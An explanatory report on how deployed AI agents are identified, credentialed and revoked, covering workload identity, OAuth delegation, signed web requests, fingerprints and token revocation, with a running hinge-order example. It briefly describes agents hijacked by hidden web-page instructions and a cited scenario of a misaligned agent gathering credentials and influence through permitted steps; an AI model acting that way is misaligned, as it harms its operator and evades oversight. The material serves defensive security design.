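# Revocable Credentials and Intrinsic Fingerprints for Identifying Deployed AI Agents

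## What there is to identify in an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out, for example by searching a catalogue, sending an email or paying an invoice. Agents now deal with people and companies other than their operators, and these outsiders often have reason to ask what they are dealing with. Two kinds of evidence can help them. An *issued credential* is a key, token or certificate that an authority gives an agent and can later cancel. An *intrinsic fingerprint* is a property of the model or its behaviour that someone can measure without the agent presenting any credential. Examples are the exact numbers in the model's weight files, its habits of answering or clicking, and a statistical mark in its output.

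Other industries have long had ways to identify individual products. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of tail numbers, which link an aircraft to its maintenance and incident history, and serial numbers, which let manufacturers recall faulty products. AI agents have no settled equivalent, though governments have begun to ask for one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". It reports that China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities, and that Singapore's framework uses identity to establish who is accountable for each agent.

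### One order, four things to identify

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent. Its engineers download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's output. They write a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) with a budget and a list of permitted goods. They also set up a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, assembles the text it reads and carries out its actions. The agent then orders 4,000 hinges from a supplier on credit. Similar arrangements already exist. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon's marketplace for business software lets companies give agents a budget and rules and leave the buying to them.

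The supplier is the *relying party*, the service or person that must decide whether to trust an agent's claimed identity. If the supplier asks which agent sent the order, at least four answers are correct.

One thing to identify is the name of the model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws a similar four-way division. It observes that two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at this level, even if they behave differently in context. Thousands of firms may have downloaded the model that the furniture maker uses. The supplier could use the model's name to check for known weaknesses, but not to find out who will pay for the hinges.

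Another answer is the configured agent, which is the model together with its system prompt, tools and permissions. A furniture maker's purchasing agent and a dentist's booking assistant can have identical weights and still be different agents for a supplier's purposes. Configuration is also easy to change, since an engineer can quickly rewrite the prompt. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, because an attacker can insert instructions into the prompt, steal the agent's credentials or abuse its tools without altering the model.

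The *instance* is one particular running agent, as distinct from all others that use the same model. The furniture maker might run forty copies of its purchasing agent, one for each order. If one of them reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and starts ordering millions of hinges, the supplier would like to block that one and keep trading with the other thirty-nine.

What counts as one instance is partly a matter of convention. Engineers who run servers tend to count processes or containers. Chan and colleagues instead define an instance by an interaction history and the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Under this definition, a user who regenerates a reply creates a second instance, because the two conversations can then diverge. Neither count follows the hardware closely. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) notes that several agents may share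 one device and one agent may use several devices and connections, which makes an internet address or a device number a poor identifier for an agent.

The last answer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Here the principal is the furniture maker, and for a supplier extending credit this is probably the answer that matters most. It is also easy to lose track of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases in which investigators have found the agent at fault but cannot trace it to anyone accountable. Several principals may share the account the agent acted through, the agent may serve many users while nobody logs who asked for which task, or the organisation may never have connected its agents to named owners. Such gaps seem to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that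 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (strings of characters that give access to a service) and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity record that comes close to covering all four levels. It includes the instance, the operator, the authorising human or process, the available tools, the scope and duration of the authority, and enough evidence to reconstruct later actions, but it has no separate entry for the model. That omission is defensible if the aim is to control access, but awkward if the supplier has agreed to deal only with agents running a model that passed some safety test.

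### Identifying, authenticating and attributing

People use "identify" loosely for several different tasks. Strictly, to identify an agent is to single it out from others. A label on the order such as "purchasing agent 7, furniture maker" could do this, but anyone could type it.

Authenticating means proving such a claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* of digital identity defines authentication as proving possession and control of something already bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Attributing means connecting an action to an agent or a principal after the fact. If the hinges arrive and the furniture maker denies having ordered them, the supplier needs evidence that will persuade a third party weeks later, and the check that let the order in may not provide it. If forty instances share a key, the key can show that the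 order came from someone with access to the furniture maker's account, but not which instance sent it.

Authorisation is the separate question of whether the agent was allowed to spend the money, and it usually depends on tokens that record what a principal has delegated. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists separate sets of questions about identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing. Its proposed project focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they reach. The project leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, and the purchasing agent is one of these from the supplier's point of view.

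Issued credentials and intrinsic fingerprints do these jobs unequally because they attach to different things. A credential check shows that whoever sent the message could use a certain key. The check succeeds whether the key is on the furniture maker's server with the intended model, on that server with a different model that someone installed last night, or on a thief's laptop. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about SPIFFE, a widely used standard for giving credentials to running software, which certifies the machine or container but not the model weights inside. To link the key to the furniture maker, the supplier relies on the issuer having recorded the right owner.

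A fingerprint has the opposite limitation, because it comes from the weights or the behaviour they produce, and every copy of the model shares it. A supplier who recognises the model behind an order knows only that the sender is one of that model's users. Some fingerprints are a little more specific. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes seven browsing-agent products, each with its own software around the model, and *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) found that its method recognised a particular pairing of model and harness. But two customers running the same unmodified product would leave much the same traces.

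Neither kind of evidence shows that an agent will behave well. A model can respond differently to the same request, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude from this that even a sound proof of an agent's identity does not establish what the agent will do next.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most issued credentials depend on a few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or to find two inputs that produce the same output. Changing the order from 4,000 hinges to 40,000 changes its hash completely. Hashing a model's files gives a *weight hash*, which changes if any bit of the files changes.

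A *public-key signature* shows who approved a piece of data. The furniture maker generates two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. The agent's software hashes the order and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. The supplier's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the order. Only someone with the private key could have produced a valid signature, and altering the order afterwards makes it invalid. This gives the supplier some protection if the furniture maker later disowns the order. The signature does not stop an eavesdropper from sending the same signed order again, which is called a *replay attack*.

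The supplier still has to know that the public key belongs to the furniture maker and not to someone using its name. It can confirm this with a *certificate*, a document that ties a name to a public key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The supplier checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then the agent's signature on the order. The supplier's confidence is limited by how carefully the authority checked that the key belonged to the furniture maker before signing.

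Many agents carry a simpler credential called a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that bearer tokens and fixed API keys do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The usual remedy is *proof of possession*, a fresh signature showing that the presenter holds the private key tied to a credential. In one common form, the supplier sends a random number that it has never used before and the agent signs it. The agent never sends the private key, and a recording of the exchange can't be reused because the next number will be different. Someone who steals the private key can still impersonate the agent.

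### Scores, errors and unknown models

A signature check gives a yes or a no, and with sound cryptography the chance that a forged signature passes is negligible. Fingerprints based on behaviour give a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a match. The *false positive rate* is how often a test reports something that is not there. Depending on the test, this could be a match between two unrelated models, a mismatch between a service and the model it really runs, or a mark in text that nobody marked.

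Even a test with a low false mismatch rate can raise mostly false alarms when substitutions are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier screens 10,000 orders for agents running a model other than the one declared, and that 50 of the orders come from such agents. A test that catches 90% of the substitutions and has a false mismatch rate of 1% raises 45 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly two in three alarms involve honest customers. A supplier might reasonably use such a test to decide which customers to check more closely, but refusing orders because of it would be hard to justify.

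It also matters whether the model is known to be among the candidates. In a *closed-set* problem it is, and the task is to pick the right one. In an *open-set* problem the model may be new to the identifier, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer.

Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness, recorded their clicks, scrolls and timings, and trained a classifier to identify the model. When the training data included all 14, Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest to recognise, reaching 96.1% on one set of tasks by F1, a score that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. The researchers then left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could distinguish that model's traces from those of the models it was trained on, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the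 four sets of tasks, worse than chance. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model can be easy to recognise among known models and yet, when it is missing from the training data, look enough like one of them to be mistaken for it.

The supplier's problem is open-set because any customer can switch to a newly released model or train a private version. Accuracy measured in a closed-set experiment is therefore likely to overstate how well a method will work on the supplier's real orders.

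### An ID for every instance

Chan and colleagues made an early and detailed proposal for giving each instance of an agent its own ID. The ID has two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string that refers to one instance; in the version they work through, it joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. The *attributes* are other information that might help someone decide how to deal with that instance. They suggest starting with the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. If the purchasing agent started three helpers to compare prices, each helper's ID would include the purchasing agent's ID.

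They argue that existing mechanisms do not do this. An API token identifies a user or device to one service, so it cannot show that an agent misbehaving on one site is the same one that misbehaved on another. A user account only separates one customer's activity from another's. Watermarks, which are statistical signals deliberately put into outputs, are meant, they say, to show that content came from an AI, not which system it came from.

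The supplier can rely on an ID only if it is unchanged since its author created it, the claimed author is the real one, and the ID belongs to the instance placing the order. Chan and colleagues derive a threat from the failure of each condition. In *tampering*, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the supplier, perhaps deleting a record of past incidents. The encryption that already protects ordinary web traffic largely prevents this. In *ID spoofing*, the attacker makes up an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. Genuine authors can counter this by signing their IDs.

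*Instance spoofing*, in which an attacker attaches a genuine ID to their own agent, is harder to deal with. The signature is still valid because the ID's author did sign it, though for a different instance. Bearer tokens have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues propose binding the ID cryptographically to particular outputs, and they cite C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to content, as a possible model.

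Even if a scheme defeats all three threats, the supplier must still trust the author, who may be careless. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy from verifiability, and note that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

The larger difficulty is who issues the ID. The proposal relies on deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, to attach an ID to each new session. The furniture maker runs its own copy of an open-weight model, so it has no deployer. Chan and colleagues leave this case to future work, suggesting only that an automated service could issue IDs to such users, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates. They recommend limited experiments where the stakes are high, such as in large financial transactions, and think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate.

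The later *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently. *Identity binding* connects an agent or its actions to a legal person, *certification* vouches for claims about the agent, and the agent ID combines the results. This suits the supplier better because linking the agent to its principal becomes a separate function instead of one optional attribute among many. IDs can still be stolen, as the paper acknowledges.

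### Compromise, fine-tuning and impersonation

An identification method that works under stable conditions may fail when something changes. Three kinds of change are especially useful as tests.

*Compromise* means that someone takes over a key or a machine. For example, an intruder might copy the purchasing agent's private key or gain control of the server where the agent runs. It then matters whether the evidence still points to the furniture maker's agent when the intruder is placing orders, whether anyone can notice, and whether anyone can stop it. Issued credentials have an advantage in stopping an intruder because the issuer can *revoke* them (cancel them before they expire), while nobody can cancel a fingerprint.

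*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights. If the furniture maker fine-tuned its model on ten years of past orders, the agent's key would still work, but the weight hash would no longer match. Chan and colleagues would give the fine-tuned system a new system identifier linked to the old one. Bengio and colleagues want developers to signal such changes so that they trigger a fresh attestation, a signed report of what software or model is in use. Users of identification methods can have conflicting needs. A supplier who approved one exact model needs to detect even the slightest change, while a developer trying to find out whether a product derives from its model needs a fingerprint that persists through fine-tuning.

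*Impersonation* means that one agent or model passes for another. A stranger's agent may order hinges in the furniture maker's name, or a hosting company that the furniture maker pays to run a large, expensive model may run a small, cheap one under the same label. Ramil and colleagues list these as separate threats, spoofing and model swapping. The distinction is useful because a signature check exposes the false order if the stranger has no access to the furniture maker's key, but it doesn't detect the swapped model, since the orders are still signed with the right key.

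## Issuing and checking an agent's keys and certificates

A signature on the hinge order helps the supplier only if the right software received the key. A new employee can show a passport before getting a password, but a purchasing agent that starts unattended on a rented server has no equivalent. If an engineer leaves a password for it in a file, anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent. Engineers solved this problem for ordinary server software long before AI agents, and most current schemes for agents reuse that solution.

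### A certificate for a running process

*Workload identity* removes the need to give a program a secret at the start. It identifies a running program, called a workload, by properties that the machine can observe. The workload often runs in a container, which is a package holding the program and the files it needs. SPIFFE is the best-known standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is the software that usually implements it.

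The furniture maker's administrators first write a registration entry. It contains a name such as `spiffe://furniture-maker/purchasing-agent`, where `furniture-maker` is the *trust domain*, roughly the set of systems that the company's certificate authority covers. The entry also lists the properties a process must have to receive that name. Otsuka and colleagues mention the process's user ID on the machine, its service account, the digest (hash) of its container image, and the cloud provider's information about the server.

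SPIRE runs a small background program on every machine. When the purchasing agent starts, its software requests an identity from that program without sending a password. The background program gets the requesting process's properties from the operating system and compares them with the registered entries. Because the properties come from the operating system rather than from the process, a rogue program on the same server can't obtain the certificate just by giving the agent's name.

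If the properties match, the agent gets an *SVID*, or SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document. This can be an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use, together with a private key. It can also be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text used as a bearer token. Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it, so the certificate is safer where both ends support it. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the software renews them automatically.

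The agent can now connect to the supplier using *mutual TLS*, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. When a person shops online, normally only the shop's server does this. The agent's software and the supplier's server exchange certificates, and each signs data specific to that connection with its private key. Each end checks the other's signature, then checks that the other's certificate comes from an authority it accepts. Finally, the supplier's server looks up the agent's SPIFFE name in its list of customers who may order on credit.

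Inside one company, both ends of a connection accept the same certificate authority. The furniture maker and the supplier have different authorities, so the supplier must first obtain the furniture maker's root certificate and decide whether to accept it, and nothing in the certificate helps with that decision. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by a group of identity specialists, companies now handle this with lists of approved partners, unsigned descriptions of services, and keys that staff register by hand. The group doubts that this can work once agents from many organisations deal with one another. It prefers a federation, in which recognised authorities sign statements about their members and their members' keys, and software can check the chain of signatures automatically.

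Of the properties SPIRE can check, the container digest comes closest to identifying the model, but changing the model's weights changes the digest only if they are stored inside the container. If the weights are on a separate disk, or if the agent calls a hosted model over the network, someone can replace the model and the agent will still qualify for its certificate.

Workload identity distinguishes instances better. The furniture maker's forty purchasing agents could all match one registration entry and receive the same name, but each would have its own key and certificate. A supplier that records the certificates could block one misbehaving copy and keep trading with the others, at least until renewal replaces that copy's certificate.

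Mutual TLS covers a single connection, but an order often crosses several. If the supplier has a gateway that receives all outside traffic and opens a second connection to the ordering system, the ordering system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Otsuka and colleagues describe AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. AIMS addresses this problem with *proof tokens*. For each request, the agent signs the request type, the address, the time and a number it has never used before. That signature can travel with the order past the gateway. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security considerations section contained only the words "TODO Security".

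Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE in production, together with OAuth, a standard for delegating access, and related IETF work. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that workload identity, the approach SPIFFE takes, suits servers but fits developers' own machines poorly, and that it has no role for a person who approves what the agent does. He proposes a separate program that keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, out of the model's reach. The harness, not the model, supplies the service's address for each signature. If a malicious page persuades the model to contact an impostor's site, there is no key for that site and the agent can't log in. Ganesan argues for this design but has not yet built a full version.

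### Acting for someone else

A workload certificate identifies software, but the supplier also wants to know whose money the software may spend. Companies often handle this badly by giving the agent an employee's login. Members of the OpenID Foundation group report that private equity firms use AI assistants to read confidential deal documents under partners' credentials, and that insurers use agents to decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record everything under the employee's name. If a claim goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell whether the adjuster or the agent decided it.

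OAuth was designed to let software use an account without the owner's password. An *authorisation server* issues an *access token*, a credential that lists what the holder may do, and services check the token. The extension that matters most for agents is *token exchange*. The agent's software sends the authorisation server the agent's own credential and a token belonging to the person it works for. The server returns a new token that names the person or organisation in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.

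For the hinge order, the main fields might look like this (the values are invented and simplified):

| Field | Value for the purchasing agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | furniture-maker-auth | The authorisation server that issued and signed the token |
| `sub` | purchasing-manager | The principal, on whose behalf the agent is acting |
| `act` | purchasing-agent-7 | The agent that is acting |
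| `aud` | hinge-supplier | The only service that should accept the token |
| `authorization_details` | order hinges, at most 5,000 | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | ten minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
| `cnf` | hash of the agent's public key | The key whose holder may use the token |

The supplier has to read `sub` together with `iss`, because "purchasing-manager" means little until the supplier knows which company's server used the name. If the supplier extends credit to the company, the issuer may matter more than the individual. The `cnf` field turns a bearer token into one that requires proof of possession. In one version of this, called DPoP, the agent signs each request with the matching private key. NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft.

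Older tokens list permissions as short labels such as "create orders", which can't specify a quantity or a budget. The limit of 5,000 hinges therefore relies on a fairly recent extension that lets a token include such details. NIST's August post points to this extension, called Rich Authorization Requests.

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a helper to compare prices in several suppliers' catalogues. The helper needs permission only to read catalogues. If it received the purchasing agent's token and the matching key, hidden instructions on a catalogue page could lead it to place an order. Security specialists therefore want each delegation to narrow the permissions and never widen them, a rule they call *scope attenuation*. Under this rule, no helper, or helper's helper, can do anything the purchasing manager did not authorise. The manager can work out the worst case from the first token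 alone, without knowing how many agents will take part. Without the rule, powers can also add up in ways nobody intended. The OpenID Foundation group gives the example of an agent that can impersonate both a colleague with access to email and another with access to financial systems.

Enforcing the rule across companies is still difficult. Token exchange allows nested `act` fields, so a token could list the helper as the current actor and the purchasing agent as the previous one. But the standard treats earlier actors as information only, and requires services to base access decisions on the principal and the current actor. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain verify the authorisation back to the original person. They add that services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one company's token allows the holder to "manage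 orders" and the next company's token allows it to "buy goods", software can't reliably tell which permission is narrower.

In Ganesan's design, a person signs a *mandate* that states which services an agent may use, which actions it may take, and when these permissions expire. A helper's mandate must not exceed the original in any of these respects. A program can check this automatically, provided everyone describes services and actions in the same format.

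OAuth's designers also expected a person at a browser to click "allow", but the purchasing manager may be asleep when the agent finds its hinges. An existing extension, CIBA, sends the request to the manager's phone and issues the token after approval. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with autonomous agents. NIST adds that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading them. So the name in the `sub` field shows whose authority the agent used, but it is weaker evidence that this person considered the order.

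### Agents that visit websites

Tokens work where the agent's user has an account or the two companies have an arrangement, but agents do much of their work on the web without either. When the purchasing agent browses the supplier's public catalogue, the usual clue to its identity is the `User-Agent` header, a line of text in each request that names the program making it. The sender can put anything in this line. A scraper can use the name of a well-known shopping agent to get past a block, and an agent can use the name of an ordinary browser to pass as a person. Some operators publish the network addresses their crawlers use so that websites can check where a request came from. This check works less well for agents that run on customers' own devices or share a cloud provider's addresses with thousands of other programs.

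*Web Bot Auth* replaces an agent's self-declared name with a signature. It builds on an IETF standard for signing web requests, and the IETF set up a working group in 2025 to develop Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was an early adopter that year, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, began checking the signatures.

The operator of an agent publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own website. For each request, the agent's software signs the address of the site it is visiting, the current time and an expiry time, and adds a header with the location of the public keys. The receiving site fetches the keys, which it can store for later visits, and checks the signature. Someone who copies the headers can't use them at another site because the signature covers the destination, and can't use them for long at the same site because the signature expires.

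A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with a private key belonging to that website's operator. How much the supplier learns depends on who the operator is. If the furniture maker runs its own agent and publishes the key on its own site, the supplier can trace the request to the principal. If an employee uses a commercial browsing product, the supplier can trace the request only to the company that makes the product, which may have millions of other customers. The minimum signature also does not cover the contents of the request, so it would not help the supplier prove later that an order was for 4,000 hinges and not 400.

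An unsigned request could come from a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the scheme, or an impostor. A site can stop the crudest kind of impersonation by refusing unsigned requests that use the name of an operator known to sign all of its traffic. This doesn't stop an agent that claims to be a person with a browser, because people aren't expected to sign their requests.

NIST warns that a business with a consumer site has almost no control over the agents its customers use, and may be unable to tell whether a customer or an agent has logged in if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that would link to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early-stage.

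### Agent cards and decentralised identifiers

Agents that deal with each other directly need a way to find out what the other does. Google's Agent2Agent protocol provides this information in an *agent card*, a small file at a standard web location that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher may sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the contents. An operator can therefore sign a card that describes a poor agent as an excellent one.

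This allows a kind of impersonation that signature checks can't catch. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks in a system by exaggerating its abilities on its card, without stealing a key or using another agent's name. If the furniture maker's agent chose a freight company by reading cards, it could give the job to a fraudulent agent with a valid identity.

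*Decentralised identifiers*, or DIDs, are meant for agents that have no common authority. Whoever sets up the agent generates a key pair and registers an identifier, in some schemes on a blockchain, along with a public document containing the public key. Anyone can look up the document and challenge the agent to sign a fresh number. A valid signature proves that today's agent has the same key as last week's, but not who is behind it, since anyone can create an identifier. The agent needs a *verifiable credential* to prove that. This is a statement about the agent signed by an issuer, such as "this agent may buy on behalf of the furniture maker".

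Xu and colleagues add a challenge about the agent's current state, including its context and workload, because a credential from last month can't show whether an agent is working properly now. They tested the system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where delays stayed within seconds and fees came to less than a dollar. They assume in their security analysis that issuers behave correctly, so the supplier still has to decide which issuers to trust, much as it did with the furniture maker's root certificate.

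### What deployed agents use

Most agents appear to use much simpler methods than these. The best available count covers servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials. 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived bearer credentials that users create for themselves, and 8.5% used OAuth.

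These figures measure published software, not traffic. A project that nobody runs counts as much as a server handling millions of requests, and commercial services that keep their code private don't appear. OAuth's share of real use could well be higher. Still, developers often start from open-source examples, so the practices in those examples are likely to spread.

The survey finding that nearly half of organisations run agents on shared API keys supports the same conclusion. Otsuka and colleagues, who take that figure from another report, add that other organisations let agents inherit people's credentials. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, a category that covers all kinds of software accounts. The analysis found 144 non-human identities for every human one. At that ratio, it would be hard for staff to set up each account by hand.

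The OpenID Foundation group offers some reasons for the slow uptake. Identity teams say they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems, and reusing an existing API key is the quickest way to do it. Most direct access to language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, also still required an API key when the group wrote in March 2026. Companies that do use tokens can lose much of the benefit by letting them last too long. Members had seen tokens with four-month lifetimes in production, whereas the group recommends minutes for most agent tasks.

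Otsuka and colleagues report that even with OAuth, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each tool. A purchasing agent that needs a server only for its price list might also be able to cancel orders.

### NIST's position

NIST has not issued a standard for agent identity. In its February 2026 concept paper, which consisted mostly of questions, Booth and colleagues asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. They also listed existing standards that a demonstration project might use, including SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

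In an August post, NIST took a firmer view, arguing that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considered SPIFFE and OAuth a sound basis for agents inside companies and expected newer standards to extend them. It also warned that ordinary users will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

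On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as a planned project.

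Enterprise Security Tech reports on similar government guidance, which recommends treating each agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. In one of the guidance's scenarios, which is close to the supplier's problem, a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or changes contracts, and nothing unusual appears in the audit log.

### What a valid credential leaves open

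The main objection to all of these mechanisms, made by Otsuka and colleagues, is that they authenticate a token, certificate or signed card, but not the model, its prompt or its intentions. An agent could prove its identity and then exceed its mandate because a web page contained hidden instructions, the model made up a tool call, or a new version of the model behaves differently from the old one.

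The Future of Life Institute (2026) extends the objection to an agent that nobody has attacked. If a capable model has aims that conflict with its operator's, the operator may have given it the access it needs to pursue them. It could gather data, credentials and influence through a series of steps that are each permitted. The institute compares such an agent to a malicious insider, except that it has no colleagues who might notice a change in its behaviour.

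People who write identity standards accept much of this. The OpenID Foundation group lists hidden instructions and deceptive models among the risks, but argues that controls on the model are not enough either. A model that resisted every hidden instruction would still be dangerous if it had excessive privileges, or if its credentials left no usable record of what it did. The group also wants more of the protection to come from conventional software that runs before the model receives a request, since developers can test that code and predict what it will do.

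The reply is a persuasive case for issuing proper credentials, but it doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a web page hijacks the purchasing agent. The token in the table limits the damage to 5,000 hinges, from one supplier, within ten minutes, and the furniture maker's name is on the order. With a shared API key, the order might have no limit and no name on it. But an order for 5,000 hinges that nobody wants would still pass every check, because it is within the agent's permissions.

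Some designers have tried to tie the credential to the model itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that stores a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's DID document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. This could expose a swapped model if someone checks which model is actually running. It would not expose the hijacked purchasing agent, which still runs the weights the furniture maker installed.

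## Revoking a credential after theft or misuse

If someone notices that a thief has the purchasing agent's token, or that the agent is ordering unwanted hinges, the furniture maker can cancel the credential. Cancelling it changes only the issuer's records. The signature on a revoked certificate is still mathematically correct, and a copied token still contains the same characters. The supplier therefore benefits only if its software receives the update before the thief's next order.

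### How a credential stops working

The simplest method is *expiry*. The issuer writes an end time into the token or certificate, and the supplier's software compares it with its own clock, without contacting anyone. If the software skips the comparison, an old token may keep working until the issuer changes its signing key. The drawback of expiry is that the issuer has to choose the end time before anyone knows about a theft.

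Token lifetimes vary widely, so expiry stops some stolen tokens much sooner than others. Okta, which sells identity software, examined login tokens from 5,871 malware-infected computers, in a dataset that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found that 29% of the Anthropic tokens (164 of 561) and 94% of the Google tokens (9,213 of 9,829) had not yet expired. These tokens were for browser sessions and were not issued to agents, and the providers may have revoked some of the unexpired ones.

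Short-lived access tokens often come with a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that the agent's software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who can use the refresh token can keep renewing access. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an agent may still have a working refresh token after it has finished its task.

Cancelling a credential early is harder, and how hard depends on its type. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two designs. Some tokens are only reference numbers. A service has to ask the issuer what each one permits, so the issuer can cancel a token by deleting its record. Others are self-contained, like the token for the hinge order. The supplier can verify a self-contained token without contacting anyone, so the issuer has no obvious opportunity to tell the supplier that the token has been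 cancelled. The standard therefore requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

A certificate authority can publish a *revocation list*, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates it has cancelled. The supplier's software downloads the file regularly and looks up each certificate. A similar format is under development for tokens. If the supplier never downloads the list, its software will accept cancelled certificates. If a download fails, the software can use its last copy for a while, but that copy won't include newer cancellations.

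An *online status check* covers one credential at a time. For certificates, the supplier's software sends the serial number to the authority and gets a signed reply. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the equivalent for OAuth tokens, called *token introspection*. The supplier's server sends the token to the authorisation server that issued it, which replies that the token is active or inactive. The reply may also list an active token's permissions, user and expiry time, but it does not explain why a token is inactive.

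Introspection is easier within a company than between companies. The authorisation server must authenticate whoever asks about a token, because otherwise strangers could use the server to test guessed tokens. The supplier would therefore need its own login at every customer's authorisation server. Asking about every request also adds traffic, so the standard lets services store an answer and reuse it. Richer points out that a service may then accept a revoked token while it relies on a stored answer, and that highly sensitive services can choose not to store answers.

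If the issuer's server doesn't reply, the supplier can accept the order unchecked (*fail open*) or refuse it (*fail closed*). If it fails open, revocation stops working during an outage, but if it fails closed, an outage at the furniture maker blocks the maker's own legitimate orders. The OpenID Foundation group wants systems to fail closed when they can't validate the authorities behind a credential, and warns against silently falling back on stored keys. The same rule seems sensible for the status of a token that can buy 5,000 hinges on credit, since a short delay would cost much less than a fraudulent order.

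With *shared security signals*, the issuer tells the supplier about a revocation without being asked. The OpenID Foundation has standardised messages for this, including one that reports a revoked session. The supplier must subscribe beforehand, and its software must act on each message. A lost message is hard to notice because the supplier also receives nothing when nothing has been revoked.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that a company's login system or security software could send to cancel all of a user's tokens at another service. The receiving server must cancel the refresh tokens and make the user log in again. Cancelling access tokens is optional, since it may not be technically feasible. The server's immediate reply confirms only that the process has begun. The server can send a second message when it has finished, but doesn't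 have to.

Cancelling by user can also stop more agents than intended. If all forty purchasing agents act for the same manager, one such request would stop them all from renewing their access until the manager logged in again. The OpenID Foundation group asks for a way to cancel one agent's identity in real time without affecting its owner's account or other agents. That is possible only if each agent has its own credential, because a company whose agents share an API key can't revoke it for one without stopping the rest.

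### How long a thief can use a stolen token

Suppose a thief copies a token at the moment of issue. Call the token's lifetime *L*, the time until someone notices the theft and revokes the token *D*, the time the revocation takes to spread *P*, and the longest time the supplier reuses a stored answer *C*. If the supplier checks the token's status, the thief can use it for at most

min(*L*, *D* + *P* + *C*).

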